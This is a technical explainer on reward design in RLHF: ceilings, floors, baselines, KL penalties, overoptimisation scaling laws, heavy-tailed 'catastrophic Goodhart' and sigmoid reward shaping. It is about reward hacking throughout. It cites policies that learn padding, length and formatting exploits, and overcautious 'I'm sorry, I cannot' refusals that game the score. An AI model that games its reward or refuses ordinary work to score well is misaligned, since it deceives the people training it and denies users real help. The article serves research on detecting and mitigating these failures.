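# Graded Rewards in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Ceilings, Floors, Baselines and How They Are Gamed

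## How a score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on scores for their own answers. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect people's judgements of its answers, train a second network to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted scores more probable. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it within post-training, the stage after a model's first training on large amounts of text, alongside a newer method that bases the reward on whether an answer is correct. In other systems, another language model grades each answer against a list of criteria.

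Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing responses. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. A reward is graded when it can take more than two values, so that a mediocre answer earns something between a bad one and a good one. What the policy learns depends on the highest and lowest possible rewards (the ceiling and the floor) and on the baseline, which training subtracts from each reward before using it.

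School marks show most of what can go wrong with graded rewards. Suppose a teacher marks essays out of ten. Ten is the ceiling, the highest reward any response can earn, and zero is the floor, the lowest. If practice brings the whole class to nine or ten, the marks are in saturation: they are so close to the ceiling that they hardly separate a good essay from an excellent one, and a pupil who sees only the mark cannot tell what to improve. The same problem occurs at the floor when a class of beginners all get zero. The mark is also a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the teacher actually wants from an essay. Suppose the teacher is short of time and tends to give credit for length and quotations. A pupil who pads an essay with quotations from books he has not read is reward hacking, that is, raising the proxy by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. Overoptimisation is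 the pattern that can develop over a term as pupils chase marks. Their essays improve at first, since longer and better-documented essays often are better, but past some point the marks keep rising while the essays get worse. The ceiling does not prevent this, because padding may well be the quickest way to ten.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models are trained on comparisons between answers rather than scores for individual answers. For the InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to the same prompt by preference. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

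To get from pairs to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score $r$ and ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that a person will prefer $a$. During fitting, the network scores both responses in a pair, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$. Each training step changes the network's parameters to widen the gap in the winner's favour.

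Only the difference between the two scores enters this loss. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes this as a question of identifiability. The scores are unique only if the comparisons link all the items together and the statistician imposes an extra condition, for instance that the scores sum to zero. For language models, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that one can add a different amount for every prompt, since people only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore need not mean that the first response is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the similar point that scores can be meaningfully compared only where similar training comparisons connect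 them. The unit of the scale is not arbitrary, however, because doubling all scores would change a predicted 73% to 88%.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point of the reward by hand. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the reward model's loss, so before reinforcement learning began, they shifted the scores to make answers written by their own labelers average 0. This zero was a convention, and a negative score meant only that an answer scored below the average human demonstration.

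The score has no ceiling either. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the last layer of the reward model is linear and can output any number. The loss sets no limit on a single pair, because it keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.002 at 6, and never reaches zero. Disagreement among labelers keeps the gaps finite. If 73% of people prefer $a$, a gap of 1 fits best and a wider one fits worse. In InstructGPT, labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. But this limit applies only to responses like those in the comparison data. During training, a policy may start to produce responses unlike any the labelers saw, and nothing in the fitting procedure limits the scores of those responses. Whether a reward model has a ceiling depends on how developers fit it. They fit an outcome reward model to labels of "correct" and "incorrect", and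 it outputs a probability, so its score stays between 0 and 1.

The fitted score predicts labelers' preferences between ordinary responses about as well as one could expect. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of the group left out, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. That is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other. The test provides little evidence of how well the score works on unusual responses.

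### From scores to updates

The aim of training is to raise the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. Nobody can compute that average over all possible texts, so the training program draws a sample. It lets the policy write a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, obtains the score $r$, and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

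Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the gradient of its logarithm, is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more probable. The advantage, $r - b$, where $b$ is the baseline, scales this step, and its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less probable. With $b = 0$, the formula is the policy gradient of the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992.

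Subtracting a baseline looks like tampering with the objective, but on average it changes nothing, provided that $b$ does not depend on the response just sampled. The proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

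The probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline therefore doesn't change the average update, but it does change the variance, which is how much single updates scatter around that average.

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 5 and 9. It has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and the softmax formula converts these logits into probabilities. All three responses are currently equally likely. The table shows how drawing each response would change the three logits, first with no baseline and then with the mean score, 5.33, as the baseline.

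| Response drawn | Score | Change to A, B, C without baseline | Advantage | Change to A, B, C with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1.33, −0.67, −0.67 | −3.33 | −2.22, +1.11, +1.11 |
| B | 5 | −1.67, +3.33, −1.67 | −0.33 | +0.11, −0.22, +0.11 |
| C | 9 | −3.00, −3.00, +6.00 | +3.67 | −1.22, −1.22, +2.44 |
| Average | 5.33 | −1.11, −0.11, +1.22 | 0 | −1.11, −0.11, +1.22 |

The bottom row is the same on both sides, as the proof requires, but the individual rows are very different. Without a baseline, drawing A makes A more probable even though it is the worst of the three, and A becomes less probable on average only because draws of B and C lower its probability by more. With the baseline, drawing A makes A less probable. The total variance of the update also falls from 21.7 to 2.7, so the program needs roughly an eighth as many samples for the same precision.

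Subtracting 10 from every score leaves the advantages unchanged. The three responses now earn −8, −5 and −1, the mean is −4.67, and the advantages are again −3.33, −0.33 and +3.67. Training reinforces C exactly as before, even though every grade is negative. Whether training encourages or discourages a response depends on the sign of its advantage, not the sign of its grade, and the advantage depends on the gaps between that response's grade and the grades of the alternatives. The InstructGPT team's choice of zero point altered none of these gaps. A designer who gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0 and leaves right answers at 1 does change the gap, doubling it from 1 to 2.

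A ceiling does change the gaps between grades. If no response can score more than 5, the grades become 2, 5 and 5, the mean drops to 4, and the advantages become −2, +1 and +1. Training now reinforces response B, which was slightly below average before the ceiling, as strongly as C, so the policy can't learn from these grades which of the two is better. A floor at 5 would instead make the grades 5, 5 and 9, which removes the difference between A and B.

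### Where the baseline comes from

The natural baseline is the average reward. Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed for a general class of learning problems that the constant baseline that minimises variance approaches the long-term average reward as the bias of the gradient estimate approaches zero. For language models this is only a rough guide. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the variance-minimising baseline is a weighted average, in which responses with larger log-probability gradients count for more. It equals the plain average only if reward and squared gradient size are uncorrelated, as they are in the three-response case, where all three gradients have the same size. In real training, the gradient grows with the length of the response, and length tends to correlate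 with reward, so Han and Hu conclude that the plain average may be far from optimal. A suboptimal baseline adds noise, which more samples can reduce, but it does not pull the policy towards the wrong responses.

Prompts differ in difficulty, so using one average score as the baseline for all of them would make every response to an easy prompt look like a success. Practical systems therefore estimate a baseline for each prompt, and there are two common ways to do it.

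One is a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward. InstructGPT used one as part of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can gain by moving the policy away from the version that produced the samples. At every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes in one step, the critic uses the prompt and the text so far to estimate the score that the finished response will receive. Training then compares this estimate with what happened next. The critic's targets come from the policy's own recent responses, so they change as the policy does. Ouyang and colleagues initialised the critic from the reward model. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, partly because training one of 175 billion could be unstable, which made it less suitable for initialising the critic. When the critic serves purely as a baseline,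 its prediction does not depend on the next token, so the two-line proof applies and a poor prediction only adds variance.

The alternative needs no second network. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the average score of the group is the baseline. Strictly, the baseline for each response should be the average score of the others, because an average that includes the response's own score is not independent of it. For scores of 2, 5 and 9, these leave-one-out baselines are 7, 5.5 and 3.5, and the advantages are −5, −0.5 and +5.5. These are the advantages in the table multiplied by 1.5, and for a group of $G$ responses the factor is $G/(G-1)$. As Han and Hu note, developers can absorb a constant factor into the learning rate, so the choice of average hardly matters in practice. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known algorithm of this family, also divides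 the advantages by the spread of the group's scores, which matters more.

The proof that a constant shift in rewards never matters assumes that the policy being updated also wrote the responses. In large systems this is often not quite true, because one program generates text and another does the training, and the two compute slightly different probabilities or the generating copy lags a few updates behind. Developers correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities, and they clip the ratios because some become extreme. Han and Hu show that after clipping, the weighted gradients no longer average to zero, so adding a constant to all rewards changes the update. Subtracting the group average from the rewards removes this dependence on the shift. That is enough if the clipping applies to whole responses, but if it applies token by token, as is common, a different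 bias generally remains unless the gradients are also centred.

### What the KL penalty buys

A policy that simply maximised a reward model's score would settle on whichever response scored highest, however strange. To prevent this, developers charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the model from which reinforcement learning started. The objective for each prompt becomes

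$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would seldom write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. Ouyang and colleagues applied the charge at each token in order to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues explain the reasoning: the penalty holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses.

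This objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The appendix of *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a compact proof. Solving the formula for $r$ and inserting the result in the objective turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which researchers on language models largely rediscovered for themselves.

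The three earlier responses scored 2, 5 and 9. If they are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 23%, 31% and 46% at $\beta = 10$, and 3%, 12% and 86% at $\beta = 2$. Adding a constant to all three scores multiplies every weight by the same factor, which $Z$ cancels, so the optimum, like the updates, depends on the scores only through their gaps. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. Their method, direct preference optimisation, rearranges the formula to express the reward through the policy's probabilities. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels $Z$, so the policy can be fitted to people's choices without a separate reward model.

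The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between any two responses by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$, where the gap is the difference in their scores. Suppose the reference model writes a nonsensical response a million times less often than a sensible one, but a flaw in the reward model favours the nonsensical one. The two become equally probable once the nonsensical response scores $13.8\,\beta$ higher (the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8), which is 28 points at $\beta = 2$. An uncapped score allows such a lead. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the odds can change by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. That is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$, far too little to make the nonsensical response likely, but about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. A ceiling therefore gives less protection when $\beta$ is small. These figures describe the optimum, which a real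 run only partly approaches because training stops after a limited number of steps and the policy can learn only from the responses it samples.

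## Training on an uncapped reward-model score

When the score has no ceiling, a policy can usually get a higher score by moving further from the reference model. Researchers need a measure of true quality to compare with the score and find where further increases stop meaning better answers, but paying people to judge the output of dozens of training runs is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model instead of human judges.

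### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their "gold" model. It scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher score always counted as the winner. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside a tenth for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score of the policy's responses throughout, but did not use that score in the optimisation.

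They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This shifts the distribution of responses without changing the policy's parameters. The KL of the new distribution from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000 (nats are the unit used with natural logarithms).

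With both methods the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gain in gold score over the initial policy against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ stands for the early gains and $\beta$ for the rate at which they erode, and both take different values for the two methods. This $\beta$ is not the coefficient on the KL penalty in the training objective. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small distances. They kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

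The gain peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ gives $d^* = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and a gain of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The gain falls back to zero at $2d^*$, which is four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$ gives $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and a gain of $\beta d^*$. This gain falls back to zero at $e \cdot d^*$, about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

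### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true score began to fall. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. The position of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a modest change in $\beta$ can move it a long way. With invented values, if $\beta$ fell from a third of $\alpha$ to a quarter, the peak would move from $d = 7.4$ to $d = 20$ and the largest gain would roughly double.

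More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not change it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for a scaling law in the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The largest gain in gold score from each proxy grew like $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for M itself. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it is clearer that the growth is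 slow than exactly what form it takes. In their theory, which assumes normally distributed quality, the KL budget should grow in step with $\log M$, so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 nats more. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of samples that approximates the KL-penalised optimum, but did not train a policy.

Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, but the larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score.

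Their result on the KL penalty fits poorly with the usual account of what the penalty does. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but its gold score at that KL was no better. The penalty made training settle earlier, which had the same effect as stopping the run early. They warned that this might depend on their hyperparameters. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports something similar for models that learn to exploit a grader. Without regularisation, the rate of reward hacking reached 49.8%. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but it also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model, so most of the benefit of training was lost.

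The peak also appears when developers don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy explains why the gold score rises less than the proxy score. It doesn't explain a fall. Suppose that the proxy score is true quality $V$ plus an independent error $X$, and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Responses with proxy score $s$ then have an average quality of

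$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, responses that score 4 have an average quality of 2. Half of the apparent gain is error, but responses with higher scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

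Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves to responses unlike those in the comparison data. Their example is length, which the reward model keeps rewarding even where extra words no longer help. In other InstructGPT experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

One of the best-of-n prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning response was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy model and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, a sentence about a tornado won, scoring 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With n = 30,000, the winning answer was a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge. Scores on single prompts are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

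### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results from a flawed reward even in principle. As above, let the reward be $U = V + X$, quality plus error. Their answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how fast the probability of a very large error shrinks. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

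$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

In other words, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. A tail that shrinks like $1/x^3$ is heavy, while the tail of a normal distribution is light.

Suppose that rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target, however high, and any KL, however small, some policy reaches the target within that KL. To construct one, pick a threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, by scaling up all the responses above the threshold by the same factor. These responses score more than $t$, so for large $t$ the average reward rises by at least about $c$. The cost is roughly

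$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $-\log P(U>t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold $t$ rises. The table shows the divergence for $c = 10$ and rewards that start at 1 and exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above $t$ after the change | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
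|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.00003 |

True quality $V$ hardly changes in the last row, because all but one response in a million come from almost the same distribution as before. The proof needs $V$ to be light-tailed here, since a tiny KL divergence can't change the average of a light-tailed quantity much, but it doesn't need error and quality to be independent. The reward can be made arbitrarily high while the responses are no better than the reference model's, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty can't be used here, because its normalising constant $Z(x)$ is infinite when the rewards have a heavy upper tail.

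The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may well not find them. In the last row, the reference model writes a response above the threshold once in $10^{21}$ attempts, so a policy that learns from its own samples would almost never sample one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training, so quality could still improve.

The argument fails when rewards have a ceiling, because it needs the reward threshold $t$ to go to infinity. Once $t$ reaches the highest possible reward, the policy can't make up for producing extreme responses less often by producing ones with even higher rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward can rise by at most the share of probability that the policy moves, which Pinsker's inequality limits to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A KL of 0.01 therefore allows a gain of at most about 0.07.

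The ceiling has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues show that passing the average reward through a bounded function does not help, since a few extreme responses can still push the average onto the flat part of the function. Capping is harmful where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. In their example, a trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss. A ceiling also does not prevent ordinary overoptimisation, which occurs with capped rubric scores too. When scores are capped at 1, the important quantity is how densely responses cluster just below the cap. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates this for each prompt to decide how far best-of-n selection should rely on the top scores.

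Another repair keeps the reward unchanged and replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between policy and reference model, so an enormous ratio on one response in a million adds very little to the penalty. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio first and then takes the logarithm. For the three rows of the table it is 11.5, 16.1 and 20.7 nats, so it rises as the KL falls toward zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a Rényi penalty keeps the reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments with artificially heavy tails and with token-level attacks on the reward, it also kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did.

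### Light tails and dependent errors

When rewards are light-tailed, a large increase in average reward requires a large KL divergence from the reference policy. Raising the average by 15 requires at least 12 nats if rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and 112 nats if they are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The KL-penalised optimum weights each response by $\exp(U/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the coefficient on the KL penalty. Since the reward $U$ is the sum of quality $V$ and error $X$, this weight equals $\exp(V/\beta)\exp(X/\beta)$. If error is also independent of quality, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality, so the policy selects for quality as strongly as it would if the reward model made no errors. It also selects for error, which increases the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, average quality grows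 without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is doubtful. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one point of average quality and is zero for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but a response that scores 6 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a lucky error, since a true quality of 6 or more occurs about once in a billion. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality returns to 0 as the required score rises. It actually approaches 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest errors to reach that score. It goes no higher, so the example still shows that light-tailed errors can stop quality from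 rising with the score when they depend on quality.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n in more detail, assuming that quality has an upper limit. If the error is independent of quality, then as n grows, quality can keep improving under normal errors, plateaus under Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, and eventually returns to that of a randomly chosen response under errors with power-law tails. If normal errors vary most among bad responses, best-of-n can end up worse than choosing at random.

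For answers that are simply right or wrong, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the decline sets in. Let right answers have a mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, all normally distributed. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

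$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

When right answers lead by one point, $n^*$ is 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 260 if they differ by 0.3 and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. Two reward models that score ordinary responses similarly can therefore fail at very different amounts of optimisation.

### What measured reward models look like

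Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense.

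They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against 0.33 for the base model's usual output. It was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, far less reward per nat than in the table. The evidence favours light tails, though it comes from two fairly small models and a search of a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

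If reward models have light tails, the heavy-tail theorem doesn't explain why gold scores fell in OpenAI's 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality were dependent in those experiments, which fits the explanation based on unfamiliar responses. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open reward models.

Gui and colleagues tested more recent reward models and found that best-of-n performance seldom fell as n increased, and only in code generation. This is mildly reassuring, but they sampled just 32 responses per prompt for these tests, and choosing the best of 32 gives a KL divergence of at most about 2.5 nats from the original policy. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, accuracy did not clearly decline with any of four reward models when the model was given the question. When they withheld the question from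 one model, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256.

### Refusals, padding and other exploits

Exploits in current training tend to be more ordinary than the theorem's one-in-a-million responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) lists answer length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain runs of words among the features that policies exploit to raise their scores. The examples of hacked output in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) include overcautious replies that begin "I'm sorry, I cannot" and padded answers about Christmas and cacti. A chat model already refuses and pads fairly often, so doing either more often presumably adds little KL divergence and doesn't require a heavy tail.

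Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward model staying fixed while the policy changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same explanation. To address this, Huang and colleagues feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and retrain a small part of the reward model at every step. This raised win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0%. But the retraining pairs consist of the responses that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest. The retraining uses no new human judgements, so if padded answers already score highest, the reward model is trained again to prefer them.

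Fresh comparisons on the policy's current responses would correct that error, but collecting them costs money. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit using their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers split a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up, and it must fail once the rounds become very short.

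## Squashing the score with a sigmoid

Collecting new comparisons during training is expensive. Reward shaping, which applies a function to the score the reward model already produces, adds almost no computation. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several such functions and recommended Preference as Reward (PAR), which they first posted in February 2025. PAR turns an uncapped score into a number between 0 and 1.

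### The score as a win probability

For each prompt, the reference model also writes a response, and the reward model scores it. Training then replaces the policy's score $r$ with

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. With several reference responses, Fu and colleagues compute the probability for each and take the average, which makes the reward an estimated win rate against the reference model. They used ten reference responses per prompt by default, but one worked about as well.

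The table shows how the reward grows with the centred score, $z = r - r_{\text{ref}}$. The slope of the sigmoid at $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$.

| Centred score | Reward | Slope | Gain from two more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Training starts from the reference model, so the first centred scores are around 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. As the policy improves, each further point of score adds less reward, and above 6 it adds almost none. The sigmoid is just as flat for very low scores, so a response at −6 gets barely less reward than one at −4. This matters little as long as the policy seldom writes responses that bad.

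Subtracting $r_{\text{ref}}$ inside the sigmoid determines how steep the curve is at a given response's score, unlike a baseline, which is subtracted from the finished reward and leaves the average update unchanged. It also removes the effect of the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding 5 to every score on one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, but it would push $\sigma(r)$ close to 1 for most responses to that prompt, good and bad alike. The difference $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ stays the same because both scores rise by 5.

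### What a ceiling buys under a KL penalty

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal KL-penalised policy can raise the odds of one response against another by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ over the reference model's odds, or about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. At that $\beta$, a response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts can reach a probability of at most about 2%, and only if it earns 1 and every other response earns 0.

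PAR allows a tighter bound, because the reference model's own responses can't all earn 0. Take two responses from the reference model. The probability that the first beats the second and the probability that the second beats the first add up to 1, so the reference model's average reward is exactly 0.5 once one also averages over the choice of reference responses. The normalising constant $Z$ is the reference model's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$. By Jensen's inequality it is at least $\exp(0.5/\beta)$, and since no reward exceeds 1,

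$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z} \le \exp\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)$$

The logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and under the reference model never exceeds $0.5/\beta$, so its average under the optimal policy, the KL divergence, can't either. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence is at most 5 nats, about the same as for best-of-400 sampling.

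| $\beta$ | Largest growth in odds, rewards from 0 to 1 | Largest share of a one-in-a-million response | Largest growth in probability under PAR | Largest share under PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.02 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | almost 100% | $7 \times 10^{10}$ | no effective limit |
| 0.005 | $7 \times 10^{86}$ | almost 100% | $3 \times 10^{43}$ | no effective limit |

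At $\beta = 0.02$, the protection is gone under both calculations. The ceiling still helps at every $\beta$ because, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* notes, the optimum always exists when rewards have an upper limit. Heavy-tailed scores can otherwise make the normalising constant infinite, and the ceiling prevents this even without a floor.

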